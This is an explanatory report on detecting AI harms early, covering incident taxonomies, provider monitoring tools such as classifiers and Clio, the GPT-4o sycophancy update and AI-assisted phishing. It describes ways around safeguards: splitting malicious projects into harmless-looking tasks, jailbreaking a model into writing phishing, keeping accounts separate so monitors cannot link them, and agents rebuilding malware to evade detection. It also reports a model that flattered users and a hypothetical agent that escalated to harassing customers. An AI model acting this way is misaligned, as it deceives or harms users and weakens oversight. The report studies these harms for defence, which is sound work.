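# Early warning of AI harms: telling deliberate misuse from unintended harm

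## What an early warning system has to tell apart

Early warning of AI harms means noticing, from observable traces, that a harm involving an AI system is under way or approaching, while someone can still limit it. People do this work at companies that build AI models, social media platforms, organisations that use AI to sort patients or job applicants, and public databases of AI incidents. They look for two broad kinds of harm, which are deliberate misuse, where a person uses an AI system to deceive, defraud or manipulate, and unintended harm, where a system does damage that nobody set out to cause. The two kinds need different remedies, such as banning a fraudster's account or retraining a biased screening tool, but when a trace first appears, it is often unclear which kind of harm it belongs to.

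OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts whose operators drafted phishing emails in Chinese, English and Japanese, meant to trick readers into giving up a password or opening malicious software. The operators typically asked for a short, formally polite message from an invented academic or conference organiser, and then for small changes, such as a different tone, a regional word or the name of an institution. Anyone at OpenAI who looked at a single request would have seen what looked like a scholar polishing an invitation, and the recipient would have seen only the invitation, perhaps with implausible contact details left uncorrected under the signature.

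On 11 September 2025, websites posing as independent local newsrooms published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo, all within three minutes. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report from Claude's developer Anthropic, traces about 70 such sites to one operator account. A visitor to any one site would have seen a news story with a byline, and would have had to compare articles and publication times across sites to notice anything strange.

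Suppose an employer uses an AI tool to choose applicants for interview. In January it selects 30 of every 100 men and 29 of every 100 women. By June it selects 30 and 24. A recruiter who opens any one rejected application finds nothing odd in it. The disparity appears only in the totals, so someone has to track the selection rates for men and women over time to detect it.

### Incidents, hazards and six routes to harm

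*Name it to tame it*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), offers a common vocabulary for such events. It defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm. Harm here means injury to people's health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; or damage to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that "could plausibly lead" to one of these harms.

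A phishing email that is still a draft is therefore a hazard, and it becomes an incident when someone uses it to steal a person's password and then their savings. The hiring tool causes an incident the first time it unlawfully rejects someone, even if nobody notices. The news network is harder to classify, because it takes judgement to decide whether a false story with hardly any readers has damaged a community. Other bodies define incidents differently. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit public archive, counts near misses as incidents, while the European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" mainly by harm that has already happened.

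The OECD's wording does not mention intent, so an analyst has to determine it separately. Misuse is when someone uses an AI system with intent to cause harm, against the developer's wishes. Unintended harm is harm from an AI system that neither its developer, the organisation deploying it, nor its user intended.

Those two terms leave gaps, as a finer classification shows. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), traces what Hoffmann calls the chain of harm, the series of events from a system's deployment to the damage. The idea comes from an earlier CSET framework, which counts an event as AI harm only if the harm, or the potential for it, links directly to the behaviour of an AI system. Hoffmann first identified recurring patterns in more than 200 cases from the AI Incident Database. Those cases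 were not randomly selected, and the database had since grown by more than half, so Hoffmann then tested the patterns on a random sample of 200. This work produced a list of six mechanisms.

Three of them involve someone who intends harm. In harm by design, the developer builds the system for a harmful purpose, as with "nudify" apps that turn photographs of real people into fake pornography. In misuse, only the user intends harm. In 2023, for example, people on the forum 4chan used a voice generator made by the company ElevenLabs to fake recordings of celebrities saying hateful things. Attacks on AI systems exploit weaknesses in the system. Shortly after ChatGPT's release, for instance, users found prompts that bypassed its safeguards and got it to give instructions for crimes. As this case suggests, an attack is often the first step in misuse.

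In the other three, nobody intends harm. An AI failure is an error, a malfunction or a biased output. Arkansas used an algorithm to set disabled people's hours of home care, and it miscalculated the hours of more than 19% of them because it mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy. A failure of human oversight occurs when the person who should catch a bad output lets it through. Voice recognition software that screened an English test for immigrants to Britain flagged 97% of recordings as suspicious. Human reviewers still declared more than half of those tests invalid, and the government cancelled visas based on their decisions. Integration harm comes from a system that works as intended but does not suit its setting. Starbucks used software to match shifts to predicted customer traffic, which gave workers erratic hours, often at short notice.

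### How far intent can be known

AI failures were the largest group in the random sample, with 89 of the 200 incidents (an incident can involve more than one mechanism). But Hoffmann acknowledges that dividing harms into intentional and unintentional is a simplification. Negligence and recklessness cover a wide range between consequences nobody could have foreseen and harm somebody wanted. Developers or deployers are negligent when they never consider the effects of what they are doing, and reckless when they disregard harm that is easy to foresee.

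The employer's culpability can change even if the hiring tool's behaviour does not. In the spring, when nobody at the company has compared the figures for men and women, the employer is at worst negligent. If a manager sees the June totals and leaves the tool running, the employer is better described as reckless, and if the manager likes what the totals show, the conduct is worse than reckless. The selection rates are the same in all three situations. The difference depends on what people inside the company knew and when they knew it, and an outside observer seldom has access to that information.

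Hoffmann counts an edge case as unintentional unless there is evidence of intent. In these cases, which lie on the border between harm by design and integration harm, a system does what its makers built it to do and people are harmed. The default can only move cases from harm by design to integration harm. The count of harm by design is therefore a minimum, and the count of integration harm includes an unknown number of cases in which someone knew what would happen. The large count of AI failures depends much less on the default, because those cases are identified by the system going wrong.

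Hoffmann could not classify another 48 incidents, for a different reason. The intent to harm was clear enough, but Hoffmann could not identify the AI system involved, and so could not say whether someone had misused an ordinary model or built one to cause harm. These cases do not change the balance between intended and unintended harm, but they make the share that is misuse less certain. That share matters in practice because a company can cut off a customer who abuses its model but has no control over someone who runs a purpose-built one.

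*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), which coded 9,001 incidents by type of risk, uses a similar default. It classes a fabricated political image as an influence operation if a campaign, a state or some other named group produced or spread it. It classes a single fake with no identified maker as false or misleading information, a category it otherwise defines by the absence of anyone intending to deceive, so a deliberate fake can be grouped with unintentional falsehoods because its maker is unknown.

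Schemes also define "intentional" differently. One set of labels in the AI Incident Database, which marks 560 incidents as unintentional and 416 as intentional, bases the distinction on whether the outcome was an expected result of pursuing a goal. By that test, a manager who expected erratic shifts and regretted them would still have caused them intentionally. Hoffmann, by contrast, classifies the Starbucks case as unintentional harm because the company is unlikely to have wanted the hardship. Comparing totals from two schemes therefore requires checking which meaning each one uses.

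### Three questions inside "was it deliberate?"

One difficulty is that "was it deliberate?" combines several questions: who acted, what they meant to bring about, and whether the system worked as designed. The codebook by Allmendinger and colleagues separates them. Coders record who provided the system and who deployed it. They separately record whether someone used it for its intended purpose, and are instructed to judge this by the use that led to the harm, regardless of whether the system worked. Harm can come from misuse of an accurate system or from proper use of a broken one.

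Hoffmann's six mechanisms come out as follows when one puts the three questions to each of them.

| Mechanism | Who acts | What they mean to do | Does the system work as designed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | Developer, usually with the user | Harm | Yes |
| Misuse | User | Harm, against the developer's wishes | Usually |
| Attack on an AI system | Attacker | Harm | No, the attacker makes it misbehave |
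| AI failure | Deployer or user | Ordinary work | No |
| Failure of human oversight | Reviewer, operator or driver | Ordinary work | Often not, and nobody steps in |
| Integration harm | Deployer | Ordinary work | Yes |

The last two columns do not match. Monitoring only for malfunctions will miss most misuse and all integration harm. An analyst who treats a malfunction as proof that no one intended harm will mistake an attack that causes one for an accident.

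AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision, make these questions even harder to answer. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) gives the example of a company that tells an agent to reduce the number of customers who cancel. The agent finds that pushy, guilt-laden messages lower the cancellation rate, and it escalates until the messages amount to harassment. The company wanted fewer cancellations, but to a customer the messages may look just like those of a malicious sender.

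### What makes a warning early

Lead time is the time between a warning and the harm it warns of, or the worst of that harm. A leading signal appears before the harm or while it is still small, and a lagging signal appears once the damage is done. In Arkansas, recipients had complained for a long time about their lost hours, but neither the state agency nor the software vendor found the error until a lagging signal, a lawsuit, forced them to inspect the program. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists several signals that can give hospitals using AI an earlier warning, including near-miss reports, shifts in the pattern of errors and clusters of cases where clinicians overrode the system. Someone then has to work out whether a cluster is due to chance, bias or drift, which is a change over time in the system or in the data it receives.

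Early signals tend to be weak. The operators of the fake newsrooms registered their web domains within ten weeks in mid-2025, and most of the accounts that promoted the sites date from June and July. An investigator watching registrations could have become suspicious weeks before the three-minute burst of 11 September. But a legitimate publisher's expansion would also look like a set of new websites on shared hosting, whereas near-identical articles appearing together under the names of reporters who do not exist are much harder to explain innocently. How early the warning was also depends on the harm being considered. The network published at least 8,913 articles, so the response came late if the harm began with the first false story. But Anthropic found little sign of real readers and judged that it had acted before the network could build an audience.

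Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, find that most reporting duties in the EU's AI Act and SB 53, a Californian law on the most advanced models, apply only after harm has occurred. They argue for acting sooner when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single party can see both the path to the harm and the harm itself. Their precedent comes from public health, where the World Health Organization's rules require countries to report even a single case of smallpox.

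Some harms are ongoing, so a system cannot warn of them before they start. Gomez and colleagues call these standing conditions and cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. An alarm that went off whenever such harm was present would never stop. It should instead respond to abnormal changes in the harm's rate, severity or distribution, which is how banks already monitor fraud losses. The skewed hiring tool needs the same kind of monitoring. Its lead time is the time before the harm is at its worst, because the first harm has usually happened before anyone looks.

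### Four places to look from

The provider, the company that builds a model and serves it to others, sees people's requests and the accounts they make them from. Anthropic notes that it sits upstream of the social media platforms and may catch an influence operation while its makers are still putting it together. But the provider cannot see what happens to the text after it leaves its system. If someone requests a deceptive email, the provider cannot tell from the request alone whether anyone sent it or fell for it. The provider may not even see all of the preparation, since OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) observes that the people behind such activity combine AI with websites and social media accounts and sometimes use more than one company's model.

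Online platforms and victims can see a post or message, who sent it and when, but they rarely see the prompt behind it or know which model wrote it. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) examined 499 publicly reported incidents and found that most harmed people who had not interacted with the AI system themselves. These people have no conversation with the system to check for clues.

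Deployers, such as the employer with the hiring tool or the hospital with its override logs, have the records of outcomes, and often only they can combine them. Hoffmann writes of the British visa case that biases are hard to detect in individual decisions but become apparent over a larger set, and that clearly nobody had reviewed the decisions that way. People are still needed to notice problems even where monitoring is automated. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which humans, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

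The public record, made up of news reports, court cases and the databases built on them, comes last. The OECD runs a monitor that searches the world's news every day for incidents and hazards. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* gives a delay of one to four days after an event appears in the news. The wait before a journalist hears of the harm is longer, and the OECD accepts that its monitor probably catches only a subset of cases. Posts by the people affected can shorten that wait. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) describes a method for sorting large numbers of these posts automatically, so that the delay depends on when people choose to post. Companies add little to the public record. Of 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues could match to firms' filings with the American securities regulator, the firms had reported 33.

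Each of these observers holds only part of the evidence, so detection often depends on two of them sharing what they know. In the phishing case, one email address linked the provider's evidence to the targets'. Someone had used it to register a ChatGPT account and, according to outside reports, to send phishing messages.

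## How AI companies watch the use of their models

Providers can see misuse early, but that is of little use unless they can pick out the few harmful requests from the rest. Users send millions of messages a day, far more than staff could read, so providers run fast automatic checks on much of the traffic. They save slower methods, ending with human investigation, for whatever those checks flag or are likely to miss.

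### Judging one exchange at a time

A classifier is a program that sorts its input into categories, in this case exchanges that break a provider's rules and those that don't. According to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), the company's classifiers are Claude models, each instructed or trained to detect one kind of violation. Several can run at once during a conversation. A classifier takes a request and its reply and returns a judgement, which the company can use to block the reply or flag the account for review.

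To detect known images of child abuse, Anthropic uses a simpler check. It computes a hash, a short code derived from the image file, and looks for it in databases of known material. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the American clearing house for such material (Anthropic, 2026). Of these, 12,614 came from hash matches and 2,018 from a classifier that looks for uncatalogued images.

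One of the few published accuracy figures comes from Anthropic's test of a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons. On synthetic exchanges, it correctly classified all of the harmless ones and almost 95% of the harmful ones. Real traffic is a harder test because the base rate, the share of exchanges that are harmful, is so low. Suppose one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 95% of those but also flags one harmless exchange in 1,000. In a million exchanges, it would catch 95 of the 100 harmful ones and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in ten would be correct. The same classifier would probably raise no false alarms in a test on a few hundred harmless examples.

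Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, evaluated Anthropic's classifiers on real conversations. They had a Claude model rate how concerning each conversation in a random sample was, from 1 to 5, then compared the average score for each topic with the share of conversations the classifiers had flagged. The two measures were correlated (0.71) but sometimes differed widely. The classifiers flagged 60% of the conversations in a group about writing extremely violent and sexual novels, and 31% in a group of unrestrained role-play on sensitive themes. They often missed translations of explicit text. They also flagged Dungeons & Dragons players discussing their characters' combat statistics and people who wanted help with a CV, probably because CVs are full of personal details.

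Those percentages compare one automatic judge with another, so they are not true error rates. Claude may also have refused some of the requests that the classifiers missed. In the CV case, if a flag leads to a block, the safety system causes a small unintended harm because a job seeker loses help.

Grey-zone requests could be innocent or abusive depending on context the model cannot see, so even a perfect reader of single exchanges would struggle to classify them. One example is the polite conference invitation that turned out to be a phishing email.

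### Reading back over stored conversations

Some of that context is in the rest of the conversation or in the user's earlier conversations. Anthropic lists "offline monitoring" separately from its real-time classifiers in a 2025 account of its safeguards. Review after the event can take longer and cover more text. OpenAI explains in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) that this wider context matters because a message may look harmless alone while the pattern over a long conversation, or over several, does not.

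Long records are also tedious to read, especially when each step is an AI agent's click or keystroke on a computer. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, have a model summarise individual interactions and then summarise the summaries. A summary of a week's work might show that an account had done little but click on advertisements, which would not be clear from any single click. They call the method early research. OpenAI has a related technique, "safety summaries", which it so far uses only where people may harm themselves or others.

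Reviewing conversations afterwards delays detection, so a phishing email may be in someone's inbox before the review starts. A summary can also leave out an important detail. The method also needs stored text, which providers do not always have. Anthropic, for example, excludes some trusted organisations from its analysis because it has agreed not to keep any of their data.

### Linking accounts

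Some groups spread their work over many accounts so that no single history looks alarming. To link these accounts, a provider can compare sign-up details, payments, network addresses and hours of use, as well as the text. The clues OpenAI has described publicly mostly concern language, timing and networks. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes several accounts used to draft emails in the name of a Hong Kong consultancy. Their users wrote to ChatGPT in simplified Chinese characters, which are typical of the mainland rather than Hong Kong, and were active mostly in mainland business hours. They connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location.

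None of these clues alone would justify a ban, because many innocent people write simplified Chinese or use a VPN. The case for a ban rests on several clues pointing the same way and on what the accounts were asking for. The provider can then remove the whole cluster of accounts together. OpenAI also tries to stop the same user from opening new accounts.

Investigators can find more accounts in a cluster by searching public sites for its output. For OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), they found text from ChatGPT on the social network X and checked which other accounts there had reposted it. They could link accounts to one another but could not establish which institution employed the operators. One group's internal report recommended keeping the activity of its Facebook accounts separate so that Facebook would not notice the coordination,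 and ChatGPT accounts kept separate in the same way would be harder to link. Investigators can also infer less from an attack's sophistication. Anthropic no longer treats it as a sign of a well-staffed attacker, because individuals with AI now run campaigns that needed a team a year earlier.

### Grouping conversations by topic

Classifiers find only the kinds of abuse that someone has thought to look for. Anthropic built Clio, the system that Tamkin and colleagues describe, to find the others. It works in four steps:

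1. A model reads each conversation and writes a short description of, for example, what the user wants, leaving out personal details.
2. A second model turns each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that lies close to the lists for similar meanings. An algorithm called k-means then divides the descriptions into groups of near neighbours.
3. A model reads a sample from each group and writes a title and a summary for it.
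4. The program sorts the groups into broader categories, which an analyst can browse like a map and colour by, say, how often Claude refused.

When Anthropic uses Clio for research, it adds two safeguards. It discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, and another model removes any group whose summary contains private information.

To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, so a company can afford to examine a large sample without deciding beforehand what to look for.

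In one such search, Anthropic's staff found a large group of requests for search-engine keywords on the same subject from many accounts. No single conversation broke the rules, but staff examined the accounts, concluded that they were working together to abuse the service, and removed them. They found another network because its accounts all used the same elaborate prompt for sexual role-play. Several of these schemes used formats that a search for matching text would have missed.

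Clio needs many similar conversations to detect a pattern, so it is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. Tamkin and colleagues warn that it cannot prove that a behaviour is absent. It also cannot determine what a user intended. Anthropic therefore treats a suspicious group as a lead for human reviewers and does not ban anyone based on the grouping alone.

The system is now called Anthropic Insights. In spring 2026, Anthropic let teams from Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluator METR use it for their own studies, each covering roughly 250,000 conversations (Anthropic, 2026). The researchers wrote the questions that Claude answered about each conversation, but saw only the resulting categories and percentages. A badly worded question could produce misleading categories, and nobody could read the conversations to check. Testing the questions first on WildChat, a public collection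 of chats, helped only partly because those chats differ from people's conversations with Claude. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) cite similar systems at other providers but found only Clio documented well enough to test.

### Investigators, tips and bans

At OpenAI, trained staff assess a flagged account in context, then dismiss the case, ban the user or escalate it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes the company's threat intelligence team as a safety net for harms that the automatic systems miss. The team found the accounts in that report by combining classifiers, Clio and summaries of summaries. It also gets leads from partners and public sources, according to Anthropic's outline of its methods. A tip can reveal the part of a scheme that a provider cannot observe, but only after someone outside the company has noticed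 something.

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, about 63,000 a day, which is far more than investigators could examine one by one. A year earlier, Anthropic (2025) had counted 690,000 bans in six months. The note beside the older figure mentions only violations of the usage policy, while the newer one also mentions the terms of service and the rules on which countries Anthropic serves. The sixteenfold increase in bans is therefore not evidence that misuse grew by the same amount.

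Appeals give a rough idea of how often bans are mistaken. Users filed 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans, or about 11% of the number of appeals. For the second half of 2024, Anthropic (2025) reported 36,000 appeals and 1,500 reversals, about 4%. The share of all bans that were wrong could be higher or lower than either figure, because most banned users never appeal, whether or not they deserved the ban.

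A correct detection can still fail to prevent harm. In June 2025 OpenAI's systems flagged an account for activity linked to violence. The company considered telling the Canadian police but banned the account instead, according to The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago*. The Standard reported that OpenAI had found no "credible or imminent plan for serious physical harm to others". In February 2026 the account's owner killed eight people in the town of Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for not alerting the police, DW reported.

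OpenAI had a warning eight months before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, but it lost that lead time when it decided how to respond. Whether the decision was unreasonable at the time depends partly on how many other accounts looked equally worrying but led to no harm. OpenAI has since changed its rules and says it would have referred this case to the police under the new ones (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages*, 2026).

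### The update that flattered users

Providers can use the same records to find unintended harm by examining the model's replies instead of the user's requests. OpenAI's review missed such harm in April 2025, when the company updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version was sycophantic: it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

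OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the change to training. The company trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which reward signals score the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

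Before launch, the update did well on most of OpenAI's standard tests of ability and behaviour. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. The safety tests that could stop a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, so they did not cover a model that harmed well-meaning people by agreeing with them. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, although its staff had discussed the risk. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI weighed this against the good test results and launched the update.

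The A/B test's good results deserved less weight than they got. The test relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings and users' preferences, and the update had trained the model on thumbs-up ratings. A model that has learned to please users will score well on measures of their approval. The testers' impressions were vague, but they did not depend on user approval in the same way.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI watched early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. VentureBeat (2025) reported widespread complaints by then that ChatGPT was praising almost any idea, including delusions. OpenAI has not said how much these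 complaints influenced its assessment, so it is unclear whether its internal measurements alone would have been enough to identify the problem. It has since added tests for sycophancy and committed to letting behaviour problems block a launch.

### Estimating how many users are in distress

Six months later, OpenAI published *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates the prevalence of three kinds of signs that a user may be especially vulnerable to a model's bad replies.

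| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent (for messages, also suicidal thoughts) | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The 0.07% that Gomez and colleagues cite therefore covers only psychosis and mania, and suicidal intent has a separate, larger figure. The Decoder calculated that, with about 800 million weekly users, the shares come to 560,000 people in the first row and 1.2 million in each of the others. Some people belong in more than one row.

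To produce the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what each kind of conversation looks like, had outside clinicians review its definitions, and measured how often real conversations matched. The company warns that small differences in method can greatly change the results. If 700 of a million users (0.07%) show signs of psychosis or mania, a detector that finds 90% of them and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the rest will flag 630 people correctly and 999 by mistake. The raw count would be 0.16%, more than double the true rate. An analyst who knew both error rates could correct for this, but OpenAI publishes neither, so outsiders cannot tell how accurate its estimates are.

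The figures are better read as a measure of exposure, meaning the number of conversations in which a bad reply could do serious damage. They do not measure harm done by ChatGPT, because some people in any large population are psychotic or suicidal, and the estimates include no comparison with people who do not use a chatbot. How often the model replies badly is closer to a measure of harm. OpenAI estimates that an update to its GPT-5 model cut replies that fell short of its guidelines by 65% in difficult mental health conversations. That figure is also uncertain, since the clinicians who rated replies agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time. OpenAI also expects to revise its definitions, and the revision alone could make future estimates rise or fall.

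### What providers cannot see

A provider cannot monitor a model that runs on someone else's machines. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published its trained parameters, and use it without sending requests to any company. OpenAI found rare evidence of such use in early 2026. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and it refused. The same user later had ChatGPT edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help and that the wider effort used locally installed Chinese models. If the user had edited the reports without ChatGPT, OpenAI would have known only about the refused request.

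Other groups split their work across different companies' models. OpenAI found an operation, probably Russian, that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. Each company then sees only part of the activity, and that part may look harmless.

Resold and stolen access also hides the user, because the account belongs to somebody else. Anthropic has caught resellers through their unusual traffic. But one criminal group stole an API key, the code that lets a company's software use a model, and used it for about three weeks. The provider's records would have initially linked this activity to the key's owner.

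AI companies mostly have to guess what happens after a model's output leaves their systems. When OpenAI shut down a romance scam run from Cambodia, its main evidence of the damage was what the scammers had typed into ChatGPT. Their messages suggested hundreds of targets at a time and thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify either figure. Companies may know even less about unintended harm. Anthropic specifies in an appendix that the studies by Stanford, Oxford and METR included no data from business customers, the ones who build products such as hiring tools. Even with those conversations, a provider would not know which applicants were hired.

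### The privacy objection

This monitoring means that companies process conversations that many users regard as private. Al-Sibai reported an angry reaction when OpenAI disclosed that it scanned chats for threats and might pass some to the police. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that people may find a system like Clio invasive even if it leaks nothing.

The reply that companies study patterns rather than individuals is fair for Anthropic's research use of Clio, but not for its safety work, which is the use people are most likely to worry about. Anthropic tells customers that Clio gives its employees no access to raw conversations and never analyses an individual's behaviour. For safety work, however, it switches off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results back to accounts. Anthropic needs to identify accounts in order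 to ban them.

Even the research version does not guarantee privacy. Tamkin and colleagues found no private information in the groups Clio produced from 5,000 real conversations. Annamalai and colleagues then attacked a copy of Clio that they ran on their own computers and filled with real public chats and invented medical ones. Knowing only a person's age, gender and one symptom, they recovered the medical history from up to 65% of the invented chats, though the average share fell when Clio analysed many more chats at once. Anthropic commented on the attack's feasibility, accepted that the general risk was real and said it was working on defences. An outside audit of the 2026 studies later identified no users. Annamalai and colleagues answer that the audit did not consider an attacker who could both plant conversations and read the published results. On this evidence, the danger to an ordinary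 user looks small, but nobody can put a firm limit on it.

Differential privacy can in principle set a firm limit on what published results reveal about any one person. It is a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing that person's data can change the results only slightly. Tamkin and colleagues thought it difficult to apply to rich written summaries, but *Urania* (2025) describes a system for summarising chats that provides this guarantee. Such a system would protect people in published studies, but it would not help find a particular fraudster, because it hides what any one person did.

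OpenAI defends its safety monitoring by pointing to the limits on it. Reviewers have limited access and a duty of confidentiality, users can appeal, and no human reads most conversations. TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed 'Dangerous'* reports that in 2025 the company also said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. These limits are sensible, but OpenAI sets them and can change them. By April 2026, after Tumbler Ridge, it described its criteria for police referrals as flexible enough to cover users who never mention a target, a means or a time. That flexibility may save lives, but it will probably also send the police to some people who were venting or writing fiction.

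Users largely have to trust that staff show restraint in reading their conversations. Anthropic's enforcement figures cover bans, appeals and reports of child abuse, but not how many conversations its staff opened or how many of those turned out to be innocent. With those two numbers, an outsider could begin to judge whether the intrusion is proportionate.

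## Traces left by AI-assisted phishing and fraud

To steal passwords by phishing, an attacker has to choose targets, write a convincing message (the lure), set up a domain to send it from, and deliver it. Each stage leaves a different trace, often with a different company, and the time left to prevent harm generally shrinks as the operation advances. The times below are rough because investigators seldom publish dated timelines.

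| Stage | Trace | Who can see it | Time left before harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Bulk searches for an organisation's staff, or requests to profile them | Search companies, AI providers | Hours to weeks |
| Writing lures | Many drafts of one kind of message from invented people | AI providers | Hours to days |
| Setting up domains | A new domain that imitates or suits the supposed sender | Domain registrars, security companies | Hours to weeks |
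| Sending | The same sender details or links in many inboxes | Email services, employers, recipients | Minutes to days |
| Collecting credentials | A sign-in from an unknown device, or a sudden export of a whole mailbox | Account services, employers | None for the account, perhaps hours for the data behind it |

### Choosing targets and writing lures

The clearest timings for the early stages come from an experiment in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026). Its system searched the web for university employees' email addresses, condensed the results into a profile of each person, matched each profile to an invented sender and wrote a personal email. The steps before writing took about 39 hours for 4,010 people on one graphics processor, and an attacker with ten processors could finish them in about four hours. During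 these steps, the search company could have noticed one customer looking up thousands of addresses at the same university, but no AI provider could have, because the models that handled the employees' details ran on hardware the researchers controlled.

Attackers who use a commercial model leave more traces. The operators who had ChatGPT polish conference invitations targeted Taiwan's semiconductor industry, American universities and think tanks, and ethnic and political groups critical of the Chinese Communist Party. OpenAI judged that these targets, together with the operators' use of Chinese, fitted an operation serving Chinese intelligence. Another clue was that the operators requested small edits while writing as a succession of different people. A real conference organiser may also ask for small edits to an invitation, but has little reason to keep changing identity.

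Evidence from outside OpenAI supported the same conclusion. Two security firms, Proofpoint and Volexity, had been tracking attacks that overlapped with the accounts' activity, and some of the operators' code resembled malware from those attacks. The strongest evidence was the email address that linked a ChatGPT account to the phishing messages, because unrelated groups could easily choose the same targets but would be unlikely to share an email account. This evidence came late, since nobody could report the address until the phishing messages had arrived.

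The same operators explored using DeepSeek, a Chinese model, to compile target lists from web pages and write content tailored to each person. OpenAI could not tell whether they went ahead. If they did, the traces of the two earliest stages would be with another provider or on the operators' own machines.

In a second cluster, whose operators wrote in Korean, many accounts were active only in narrow time windows, and each seemed to have one job, such as converting a browser extension or configuring a private network. The operators also drafted phishing emails, often about cryptocurrency, that posed as messages from government bodies or financial companies. Each account's history could have looked like a specialist's ordinary work, so the shared schedule was more telling than any one task. The activity overlapped with a campaign against South Korean diplomatic missions that the security firm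 Trellix had described. OpenAI banned the accounts and found the overlap consistent with what security researchers know of North Korean hackers, but could not independently establish who was behind them.

### Grey-zone requests

Many of the requests from these clusters fall into what OpenAI calls the grey zone, such as translating a text, modifying code or creating a website. ChatGPT refused openly malicious requests, so the operators asked for harmless-looking pieces and probably used them elsewhere. Anthropic saw something similar with an Iranian user who was building phishing pages and spying tools. Claude refused nine out of ten direct, plainly malicious requests, but its safeguards worked less well when the user split the project into small tasks over several sessions.

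Models fulfil some requests that are openly malicious. For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025), researchers gave Meta AI a prompt that stated their malicious intent, and it still wrote a phishing email. They sent the email to older volunteers in California and fooled some of them into clicking. A provider could have caught that request from that exchange alone.

Scam messages in a conversation are ambiguous too, because people paste suspicious texts into ChatGPT to ask whether they are genuine. OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it for scams. At that ratio, a classifier that flagged every conversation about a scam message would flag up to three from potential victims for each one from a scammer. The potential victims' questions could still serve as a warning, since they show which scams are reaching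 people, possibly before anyone has paid.

Waiting for a pattern across an account's grey-zone requests delays any response. The tenth request for an email from an invented conference organiser is much better evidence of misuse than the first, but by then the operator may have sent the first nine emails.

### Domains, sending and stolen credentials

Registrars and security companies can look for suspicious domain registrations, such as names that imitate a ministry's, and act before any email goes out. But automation makes a blocked domain easier to replace. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a Russian espionage group, apparently the one known publicly as Midnight Blizzard, that ran most of its phishing through AI-driven workflows. The workflows researched and registered domains, configured the servers, sent the emails and monitored for successful break-ins. The human operator stepped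 in mainly to refine them. Anthropic identified more than 20 targeted organisations, including government ministries, embassies and defence companies, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe.

The group also had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware and rebuild it if they did. Many such products rely on signatures, fixed patterns that identify a known threat. Anthropic argues that a capable attacker could now, in theory, change its tools faster than defenders can write new signatures. Signals based on what the attacker has to do, such as getting into an account and copying its contents, should stay useful for longer.

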